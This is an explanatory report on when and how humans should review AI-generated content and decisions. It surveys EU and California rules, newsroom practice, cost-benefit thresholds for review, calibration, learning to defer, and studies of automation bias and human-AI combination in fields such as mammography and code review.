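The European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly in its guidelines of 20 July. The term covers politics, public services, health, consumer safety and much else, so the duty applies to much more than newspapers. It includes a listed company's report to investors and a storm warning on a weather service's social media page. Internal documents, private correspondence and a consultant's advice to a client are excluded because they are not published.

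The guidelines require a reviewer with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to examine the substance of the content deliberately and check the facts. A spell-check, an automated review, or a quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the content does not count. The publisher must also make the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find.

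If someone uses AI to shorten or rephrase an article after an editor has approved it, and this changes the substance, the publisher loses the exception. A publisher that relies on the exception should therefore make approval the last step before release, or send the text back to the editor after any such change.

Article 50(4) does not prohibit publication without review. The weather service may issue its storm warning automatically and label it as automatically generated, which could be the better choice if an official would take an hour to approve it. The label does not make the warning accurate, so the service still has to test the software that writes it.

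### What newsrooms require

News organisations wrote their own rules before the AI Act applied to them. In August 2023 the Associated Press (AP) told its staff to treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material, so a journalist has to check a generated paragraph as they would check a claim from an unknown source. The Guardian had said in June 2023 that it would include significant AI-generated elements in its work only with human oversight, a specific benefit and the explicit permission of a senior editor.

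AP had also shown that some generated content might not need review. From 2014 it published automated reports on company earnings, most of which no editor read before release. The software filled templates with figures from a structured data feed, so far fewer errors were possible than in free text, and staff could test the templates in advance.

AI-generated errors can be published because editors miss them or because no editor checks the content. The technology site CNET published 77 articles written with the help of AI and said its editors had reviewed them, but in January 2023 it had to correct 41. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. A freelance writer for an outside supplier had used AI without checking the result, and the newspaper's editors had not reviewed the supplement containing the list. Stricter editing might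 have helped CNET, but the Sun-Times first needed a rule requiring editors to review content from outside suppliers.

### Messages to patients

California's AB 3030 applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. It has been in force since 1 January 2025, according to BCLP. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), requires these messages to include a disclaimer that AI generated them and clear instructions for contacting a human. The law does not cover messages about appointments, bills or other administrative matters.

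Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message; a receptionist's approval is not enough. The legislature added this exemption by amendment (Medical Board of California, 2024). AB 3030 does not define "read and reviewed" and, unlike the Commission's guidelines, sets no minimum for the review, such as checking the facts.

Biro and colleagues tested how much protection a doctor's review provides in a simulation published in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

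On average, the 20 physicians missed 66.6% of the four wrong drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Each wrong draft got past at least 13 physicians, yet 90% of the participants agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to Epocrates. If that range refers to the four drafts separately, seven to nine physicians sent each one unchanged. Since 13 to 15 did not address the error, at least four per draft must have changed something else and left the error in. A clinic that treats an edit as proof of careful review would wrongly assume that those physicians had checked the draft carefully.

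The study is small, and its four errors do not cover everything that can go wrong in such drafts. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the results do not show how often they would have made similar mistakes in replies they wrote themselves. The pattern fits automation bias, but haste could also have caused it.

Even so, the results expose a weakness in AB 3030. If a physician reads an incorrect draft, misses the error and sends the message, it appears to qualify for the exemption. The patient then receives wrong advice with no sign that AI wrote it and no instructions for reaching a person. A clinic can avoid this by keeping the contact instructions on every message, whether or not a physician has reviewed it.

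### Court filings

Lawyers already had a duty to check what they file. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators Use* (2026) describes *Malkeet Lnu v. Blanche*, in which attorneys filed briefs with nonexistent cases and misattributed quotations, denied using AI and blamed typing errors. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court sanctioned them in 2026. It said the sanctions were for breaching duties that apply however a lawyer prepares a filing, not for using AI, and warned lawyers to read everything they cite.

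California has now made such duties more specific. Benesch's *California's New AI Law* (2026) reports that a legislative committee cited a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were invented, and a researcher's catalogue of 1,641 legal decisions involving AI hallucinations.

The resulting law, SB 574, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an attorney who uses generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct any errors in material they use. They must also disclose the use of AI to the court for all documents they submit. A separate rule bars court papers from containing any citation that an attorney responsible for the filing has not personally verified.

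The citation rule applies whether or not anyone used AI. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) points out that a citation may come from a paralegal, a colleague or an old brief, and argues that the responsible attorney cannot rely solely on someone else's check. In its interpretation, reasonable verification may mean confirming that the authority exists, is still good law and supports the point the brief cites it for. A real case that does not support the argument is harder to catch than an invented one, because the attorney has to read it.

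According to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have required the attorney to read the citations personally as well as verify them. The enacted version requires only verification. An attorney could argue that this doesn't require reading a case, but would struggle to show that they verified what it says without having read it.

A court can sanction an attorney who breaches the citation rule and, except in unusual circumstances, the attorney's law firm. It cannot impose monetary sanctions on a client who has a lawyer. The attorney generally has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing after receiving the other side's motion for sanctions or the court's order to explain. Before the filing is withdrawn or corrected, the opponent may have spent days looking for a case that does not exist.

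Dechert's *Scrutiny Of AI At The Bar* (2026) notes that SB 574 does not define "reasonable steps" or what it means to delegate the practice of law to AI. Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026) asks how the duties apply when AI reviews or summarises thousands of documents and the summaries then feed into a filing. A firm should settle that question before the review starts, because an attorney cannot check a month's worth of summaries in one evening.

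### When output grows faster than review

An approval step that works at one volume may not work at twice that volume. The best evidence comes from software, where a colleague usually has to approve a proposed change, called a pull request, before a developer merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

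The average active developer's output roughly doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of this increase, since developers chose when to start using the tools. By comparing each developer with coworkers in the same months, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 46% to AI use at April 2026 levels.

Review changed much more than the output figures suggest:

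| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month. Almost all the extra reviews were approvals without comments, which roughly doubled per reviewer.

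The available figures do not show that quality fell. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These figures also don't show that the missing review was unnecessary. He and colleagues point out that the merge rate is not very informative once the approval process has become more lenient. Reversals are a better measure, but they miss service failures, code that will be hard to maintain and defects that nobody has found yet. At most, they can rule out a sudden drop in quality. An approval without comments is also ambiguous, because the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

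The study shows that a company can formally keep an approval step while reviewers pay much less attention to what they approve. It recommends deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, rather than leaving overloaded reviewers to decide case by case.

### A procedure for sorting content

An organisation can sort its generated content by type before it sets up any approval step. It should define the types narrowly. "Patient messages" is too broad a category, because it includes both appointment reminders and advice on medication. For each type, the person in charge first checks whether a law or professional rule requires review or rewards it, and then answers four questions:

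1. **Who will read it, and could they spot an error?** People who attended a meeting can correct its summary. A patient usually cannot tell that a dose is wrong.
2. **What is the worst plausible harm if it is false or incomplete?** The typical error is a poor guide here, because most errors are trivial.
3. **Can the organisation correct it before anyone acts on it?** It needs to know who has read the text and be able to reach them in time.
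4. **How long does a proper check take compared with writing the text?** A proper check includes opening the sources and looking for omissions.

If an error would do little harm and readers could easily correct it, the text can go out without approval. If an error would do serious harm and a correction would probably come too late, a qualified person should approve every item. For content in between, the organisation can review only some items, which requires comparing costs, or only the riskiest parts of each item, such as names, figures and deadlines.

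An organisation should not use the fourth question to excuse a superficial check. If checking the text properly takes longer than writing it, the organisation should have a person write it, or restrict the software to something easier to check, such as a template filled from a database.

| | Internal meeting summary | Clinical message to a patient | News story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Colleagues, most of whom were there | One patient who relies on the advice | Anyone, including people the story names |
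| Harm if false | Usually a misunderstanding or a missed task | Delayed treatment or a wrong dose | A damaged reputation or a misinformed public |
| Ease of correction | High: edit the file and tell the team | Low once the patient has acted | Low: many readers never see the correction |
| Cost of checking | Close to that of writing it, for someone who was not there | Moderate for a short reply, high for a long one | High: every name, figure and quotation has a source |
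| Result | Release without approval | Approval by a licensed clinician | Approval by an editor after a fact-check |

The software can send an internal meeting summary straight to everyone who attended, with a request to report mistakes. Having one employee approve it first would add a delay and probably catch fewer mistakes than ten participants would. But a summary may need review if someone reuses it for another purpose. Suppose a housing association's summary of a call with a tenant says that she refused a payment plan, when she asked for time to consider it. The mistake does little harm if only the employee who made the call uses the summary. But someone has to check it against the recording before another employee relies on it to start eviction proceedings. The file should therefore state that nobody has reviewed the summary.

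A clinic can send appointment reminders automatically if the software copies the time and place from the calendar. A clinician should approve any generated reply about symptoms or medication. Before judging the draft, they should read the patient's message and decide what a good answer must include. Otherwise they may polish a reply about diet when it should have asked the patient about pregnancy. The clinic can save reading time by generating drafts only for messages that need an answer. It should also let clinicians discard a poor draft with one click, since rewriting most of it may take longer than starting over.

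An editor approving a news story about a council's decision to close a library needs the minutes and the recording next to the draft, to check each vote, figure and quotation against them. The newsroom should record who approved which version, then lock the text. If a colleague later asks AI for a shorter version for the website's front page, that version needs its own approval. In the EU, the newsroom could publish the shorter version without review if it carried an AI label, but a councillor whose vote it misreported would still be entitled to complain.

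## Choosing which cases to send to a reviewer

An organisation first needs to check whether a law or professional rule requires human involvement, because reviewing some decisions does not change the legal status of the rest. Where none does, it can compare the cost of reviewing each case with the losses the review would prevent. Often it is best to review a minority of outputs and release the others.

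### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the shop's software proposes a decision on a refund, and the proposal is wrong with probability p. A reviewer notices a wrong proposal with probability d, the catch rate, and correcting it saves the shop a loss of L. A review therefore saves p × d × L on average.

The review costs c in staff time. It can also do damage. The proposal is right with probability 1 − p, and the reviewer overturns a correct proposal with probability f, at a loss of M each time. The shop should therefore review the case when

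p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

Moving every term with p to the left gives the review threshold, the probability of error above which a review is worth its cost:

p > (c + f × M) / (d × L + f × M)

Suppose a wrong decision costs the shop £200 on average, including the refund, lost custom and complaint handling. A ten-minute review costs £3. The reviewer also overturns 2% of correct decisions, and each of those mistakes costs £50. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, a review saves money on average when the probability that the decision is wrong is above 4 / 121, or 3.3%. This threshold rises to 4 / 41, or 9.8%, if the reviewer catches only 20% of errors.

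When reviewers miss most errors, each review costs the same but catches fewer of them, so on these figures the shop should send reviewers fewer cases until it has improved the reviews.

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refunds, of which 4% are wrong. If someone reviews all of them and catches 60% of the errors, the shop saves £48,000 on 240 corrected decisions. It pays £30,000 for the reviews and loses £9,600 on 192 correct decisions that the reviewer overturned, so it gains £8,400 overall. At a catch rate of 20%, the shop would lose £23,600 on the same reviews. It breaks even at a catch rate of just under 50%.

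The choice of which cases to review changes the result a great deal. Suppose the software can pick out 2,000 refunds of which 15% are wrong, leaving 8,000 of which 1.25% are wrong. There are still 400 errors in total, but 300 of them are among the 2,000 refunds picked out.

| Which refunds the shop reviews | Net result if reviewers catch 60% | Net result if reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | £8,400 gain | £23,600 loss |
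| The 2,000 riskiest | £28,300 gain | £4,300 gain |
| The other 8,000 | £19,900 loss | £27,900 loss |

If the shop chooses which cases to send for review, even the poor reviewer is worth paying. But the shop has to know roughly how good its reviewers are, and few organisations have measured this.

The shop also has to decide whose losses to count. A customer who wrongly loses £60 and never complains may cost the shop very little. If L covers only the shop's own losses, using the formula will lead to wrongful refusals being released more readily than wrongful payments. An organisation that wants to treat people fairly should include customers' losses in L, even losses it will never have to repay.

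### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The basic idea comes from machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) considers a machine that can either name a character or reject it for other handling. Chow showed that the best policy is to reject a character when the probability that the machine's best guess is wrong exceeds a fixed threshold. If correct readings carry no penalty, the threshold is the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error.

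When the reviewer is perfect (d = 1 and f = 0), the refund formula reduces to Chow's rule, and the threshold is c / L, which is £3 / £200, or 1.5%. A shop that used this threshold with a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would lose money by reviewing refunds with an error probability between 1.5% and 3.3%.

Chow's rule selects cases only by how likely the machine is to be wrong, so it is a poor guide when the reviewer struggles with the same cases. Later "learning to defer" methods, including those of Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), train the software to account for the reviewer's likely performance too. The training data must include people's decisions as well as the right answers, so that the system can learn where the reviewer does better.

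Suppose the software is unreliable on blurred photographs and on claims that refer to an earlier phone call. The reviewer can't get any more information from a blurred photograph than the software can, but can listen to a recording of the call. A rule based on the software's uncertainty sends both to the reviewer. A system that has learned to defer would send mainly the phone cases, and the shop might ask the other customers for a better photograph.

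### Where the probability of error comes from

Most software that classifies or decides can attach a score to each output. The formula needs a calibrated score, meaning that about 4% of the outputs with an estimated error probability of 4% are wrong. Raw scores often aren't calibrated.

An organisation can usually correct unreliable confidence scores with past cases for which it knows the right answer. It groups these cases by score and uses the share of errors in each group as p, the probability that a decision is wrong. If 6% of refund decisions with a raw confidence score of 0.99 turn out to be wrong, p is 6% for these cases, and at a 3.3% threshold they should go to a reviewer despite the high score. The sample has to include cases that the organisation would normally release without review, because otherwise it can't learn how many of those are wrong.

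Calibration alone does not make a score useful for choosing which cases to review. If the software gives every refund an error probability of 4%, and 4% of refunds are wrong, the score is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can only use it to review every refund or none.

When nobody has calibrated a model's scores, the same review rule can flag very different shares of its outputs. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics and compared the results with labels from human coders. She used eight set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but flagging every output with a score below 0.99 would send a reviewer anywhere from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs, depending on the set-up.

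At least 29.7% of the labels differed from the human coding in every set-up. The set-up that flagged 0.9% would therefore have sent almost none of these to a reviewer. This is partly because of how Yorke took the score, which came from the probability of a topic code at one position in the model's output. In set-ups that produced reasoning or free text first, that position could come before the final answer, so the score could belong to something other than the label it was meant to rate. No reviewers took part, so the study shows which cases would have reached them but not what they would have done.

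Some organisations run several models or prompts and send a case to a person only when the answers differ. In Yorke's data, this would have missed 191 questions, about 16% of the total, for which all eight set-ups agreed on a label that contradicted the human coders. Keeping only the unanimous questions raised the main set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, so about a fifth of the unanimous labels were still wrong by the coders' standard.

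### A statistical guarantee for automatic release

An organisation may prefer to set a limit on errors rather than put a price on each one. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) provides a way to do this for systems in which one program drafts an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first program tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts. The system releases answers that pass and sends tasks with no passing answer to an expert.

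The organisation has to choose the passing score and the maximum number of attempts. Cho and Sun show that allowing more attempts can increase the error rate among released answers, even though every answer still has to pass, because wrong answers get more chances to pass the scoring software's check. Raising the passing score doesn't necessarily reduce the error rate.

Their method tests each combination on trial tasks before launch:

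1. The organisation runs the system on trial tasks, assigning each task a passing score at random from a fixed list.
2. Experts judge every answer that passes.
3. For each combination of passing score and number of attempts, a statistical test checks whether the experts found few enough errors to rule out an error rate at or above the organisation's limit.
4. Among the combinations that pass the test, the organisation picks the one that releases the most answers.

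The test gets stricter as the number of combinations grows, because with many candidates a bad one could pass by luck. For a single combination, with a 5% limit and 95% confidence, 59 expert judgements without an error would be enough. If there were one error, the organisation would need 93 judgements in total.

Cho and Sun tried the method on questions about financial reports with a 5% limit. As they added expert judgements, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released an answer after a run of high scores, either broke the limit or released at most 1.30% of answers. Even the best rule left about three quarters of the answers to experts, but the organisation would have had evidence for releasing the rest.

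The guarantee holds only if the software stays the same and new tasks resemble the trial tasks. If a supplier updates the model, the organisation has to collect new judgements. Every error also counts equally towards the limit. A system that gets 1% of answers wrong meets a 5% limit whether those errors are misspelled company names or invented debts.

### How people respond to the software's confidence

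The refund formula uses one catch rate for all cases, although a reviewer may check some more carefully than others. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025; latest version August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how people's accuracy depends on the estimate they see and used the results to design rules for automation.

Their participants, an online sample of US adults, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. With each statement, they saw a calibrated probability that it was true, derived from GPT-4o. The model had no internet access, but the participants could search for evidence. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that improved with their accuracy.

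In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. The researchers used the answers to estimate V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the estimate x. They used local linear regression, which fits a straight line to the results near each value of x, giving the closest results the most weight, and takes the line's height there as V(x).

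They then compared V(x) with the accuracy of the software alone. If the calibrated estimate x is 0.8, the software outputs "true" and is right 80% of the time. If x is 0.1, it outputs "false" and is right 90% of the time. In general, its accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x. Automation is better wherever that accuracy exceeds V(x).

People did worse than the software when the estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, even though they could have matched the software by copying its answer from their screen. Between those values, they did better. At an estimate of 0.5, where the software's answer was no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time.

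V(x) is the accuracy after review. An answer is right after review if the person caught an error or left a correct answer alone, so V(x) = p × d + (1 − p) × (1 − f), where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the catch rate and f is the rate at which reviewers overturn correct outputs. Without review, accuracy is 1 − p, so review improves accuracy when p × d exceeds (1 − p) × f. This is the refund formula with free reviews and equal losses from both kinds of mistake. An organisation that pays its reviewers should therefore automate a wider range of cases than this experiment suggests, unless missed errors do it much more harm than wrong corrections.

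Participants put in less effort when the AI's estimate was more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement with an estimate of 1 than on one with 0.5. But Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this did little harm to their judgement. Overconfidence was a larger problem. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. In the researchers' model, removing this overconfidence raises accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people give the AI's estimate adds only 0.1. These participants overruled good estimates too often, which is the opposite of automation bias. An earlier study found that radiologists also made too little use of AI predictions, but because they distrusted the AI, not because they overrated themselves.

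In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies on new participants, who judged eight statements under each. The time in the table is an average over all statements, with zero for each one the software decided.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides clear cases; people decide the rest and see the estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
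| Software decides clear cases; people decide the rest without the estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without an estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The software alone was right 73.3% of the time. Showing people its estimate raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when they decided every case, but by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, when the software decided the clear ones. The estimates for the remaining cases were close to 0.5, so they were little help. Choosing the right cases for people therefore mattered far more than helping them with those cases, and it more than halved the time they spent.

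Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that people should see the estimate on every case they decide, because V(x) curves upwards like a bowl. With such a curve, people do at least as well when they know that one case has an estimate of 0.4 and another 0.6 as when they know only that the average is 0.5. This conclusion is the same in the versions of June 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. In June 2025, however, they called the benefit of assisting people "negligible" without qualification, and since January 2026 they have specified that it is negligible compared with selective automation. The clarification matters to an organisation that must have a person decide every case, since hiding the estimate could lower its accuracy by several points.

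Full disclosure may not always be best. If a confident estimate makes people put in much less effort, they can do better with vaguer information. The paper cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which this happened.

The August 2026 version also estimates the effect of using a better model. With web search, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, was right on 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements. Combining its estimates with the original V(x), Agarwal and colleagues predict that the best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o on the same sample. Human review would add 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, down from 2.3. If people decided every statement with the model's help, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than if the model decided alone.

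These last figures are predictions, since no new participants took part. They also assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. In the experiment, amateurs checked politically neutral statements, and every mistake counted the same. A trained claims handler with access to the customer's file might add much more. An organisation can copy the method by recording how often its own reviewers are right at each level of the software's confidence, and automating only where they do worse than the software or add too little to justify the cost.

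### One reader or two

Selection can determine how much review a case gets, rather than whether it gets any. In the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, software scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one radiologist or the standard two read it.

The software rated each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations had a single reader. The reading workload fell by 44.3%, close to the 45% expected from an average of 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2.

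With the software, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. A screening programme can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a screening has found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of the woman's last one.

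Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results for about 106,000 women:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

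The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a 35% fall and an 18% rise. The data therefore do not support AusDoc's headline, which presents the difference as a reduction achieved by the software. The trial was designed to show that the new arrangement was no more than 20% worse, and it did. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

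For most women, the programme used software in place of a second reader without a material increase in missed cancers. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists, so the trial does not show that the allocation rule caused the better detection. A hospital that adopted the rule without the marks could get different results. The trial also did not test releasing low-risk results without any review by a radiologist.

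### When there are too few reviewers

The refund formula assumes that the shop can buy as many reviews as it wants at £3 each. In practice, a team has a fixed number of hours. If there are more cases above the threshold than the team can handle, the shop has to rank them.

A system should rank cases by the expected saving per minute of the reviewer's time, not by probability of error alone, because cases differ in how much is at stake and how long they take to review. Suppose one refund has a 20% chance of being wrong and would cost £40 if it were, while another has an 8% chance and would cost £400. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, reviewing the first saves £4.80 on average and reviewing the second saves £19.20. The second should go first unless it takes more than four times as long to review.

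Waiting times add another cost, and they rise steeply as a reviewer approaches full capacity. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with one reviewer, cases arriving at random and reviews that vary in length around an average of ten minutes, the average time from arrival to decision looks like this:

| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 80% | 50 minutes |
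| 90% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Increasing the workload from 90% to 95% of capacity doubles the wait. A shop that plans for its reviewers to be busy all day will have long queues, even if it has enough staff on paper. If delay annoys customers or costs money, the shop should add to c the extra wait that each case causes for everyone behind it, which raises the review threshold.

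The shop needs to decide in advance what to do when the queue gets too long, rather than leave the choice to overloaded reviewers. It can raise the threshold so that more decisions are released automatically, let customers wait, or bring in more staff.

Another way to save time is to have people review only part of each case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan et al., 2026) tested this on about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. A language model assessed each paper on ten aspects, and a rule selected the aspects for which the system would also use a human assessment. The system predicted the papers' final review scores about as well with 20% to 30% of the human input as with all of it.

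In the simplest version of Tan and colleagues' model, a human assessment is most valuable for an aspect that matters a lot to the final decision and that the software's assessment leaves uncertain. For the housing association's letters, the employee would check the balance and the deadline but not the opening paragraph. However, Tan and colleagues assume that the human assessments are correct, so their results show how to save reviewers' time but not how to handle reviewers' mistakes.

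### Cases that need a fixed rule

An organisation should require review, whatever the software's score, for decisions where an error would do irreversible harm or cause a rare but very large loss. Average loss is a poor basis for choosing whether to review them, mainly because the organisation can't estimate the probability of error precisely enough.

Suppose the housing association has checked 3,000 automated eviction decisions and found no wrongful ones. The true error rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Say the association values the harm of a wrongful eviction at £300,000, a proper review costs £60 and reviewers catch 60% of wrongful decisions. Each review then prevents £180 of harm on average if the error rate is 0.1%, but only £18 if it is 0.01%. Both rates are consistent with the 3,000 checks, so the association can't tell from its records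 whether review is worth the cost.

The £300,000 is also little more than a guess. Nobody can fully compensate a family for losing its home, and the savings from faster decisions go to the association rather than to the people it wrongly evicts, so an overall gain does not make those evictions acceptable. A loss that would bankrupt the organisation raises a similar problem, because the organisation would not survive to collect the average gain over thousands of later cases.

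A fixed rule should depend on facts that the software can't get wrong or that someone can easily verify, such as the type of letter or the sum involved. For example, "Review every eviction notice and every refund above £1,000" is a better rule than "Review every case that the software classifies as serious", because the software may misclassify a case that needs review.

For urgent messages such as the storm warning, the fixed rule may have to be immediate release, with a person ready to correct the message.

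A reviewer who catches 60% of wrongful evictions will still miss 40% when a rule makes review mandatory. Two such reviewers would together catch 84% if their errors were independent. They will catch fewer if the second sees the first one's approval, or if both rely on the same incomplete file. The association should therefore give the second reviewer the tenant's original records and hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has reached their own.

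## Finding out whether reviewers catch errors

The review threshold depends on both the errors reviewers catch and the ones they introduce. Comparing the decisions made after review with those the software would have made alone shows whether review improves accuracy. If a shop's software gets 96% of refund decisions right but only 95% are right after review, the shop is paying for review that makes its decisions less accurate, even if reviewers have corrected hundreds of errors.

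### Three ways a review can fail

A reviewer can accept a wrong output or overturn a right one. An organization can count both kinds of mistake once it knows the right decision in each case. A reviewer can also check less carefully because the software has already given an answer. This is harder to see because it is a cause of accepted errors, not a separate result.

Suppose a reviewer approves the software's proposal to refuse a claim, although the customer's photograph shows the crack in the kettle. If the reviewer would have missed the crack even without the proposal, the shop needs better photographs or better training. If they would otherwise have spotted it, the proposal led them to miss it. To tell which explanation is right, the shop has to compare its reviewers with people who decide without the software.

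The right remedy also depends on whether reviewers more often miss the software's errors or overturn its correct decisions. Telling them to trust the software less may help them catch errors, but it may also lead them to overturn more correct decisions.

### People and software together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, software alone and the two together. MIT Sloan (2024) announced the findings on 28 October 2024, but the newest experiments date from June 2023 and predate most current models.

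The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy and error rates. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. People with software did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Experiments | Difference from the better of person or software alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
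|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Software better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than software | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, as the refund reviewer does. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a letter. The gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. The gain is also weak support for relying on people to approve generated text, because someone who writes a better letter with the software's help may not notice a wrong figure in a finished draft. In the simulation with patient messages, physicians missed two thirds of the wrong drafts.

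Whether people or the software perform better alone seems to matter most. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people did two tasks with software that was right 73% of the time in each. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with software 69%, which was worse than the software alone. When they had to identify birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with software 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software.

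This is a problem for approval steps, because organisations often buy software for tasks that it does better than their staff. But the results varied enormously between experiments, so the average can't be used to predict how a particular approval step will perform. The comparison is also strict, because it assumes that the organisation knows which of the two is better and ignores any reason other than performance to involve a person.

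The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most studies did not test the AI alone. Without the outliers, it shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant.

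AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each step, so some individual results may be wrong. But only a large, systematic error could reverse the pattern, which also matches the earlier analysis of almost entirely different studies.

In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind, too few for a firm result. The new evidence is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that splitting the work causes the improvement, but it fits Agarwal and colleagues' findings on selective automation.

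### What a wrong suggestion does to an expert

An approval step matters most when the software is wrong, but averages across experiments hide what happens in those cases. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested them by planting wrong suggestions. The researchers told 27 radiologists that a new AI system had rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The system didn't exist, and the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves.

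According to the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The last column of the table combines the two results for a set of 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Correct ratings across such a set |
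|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

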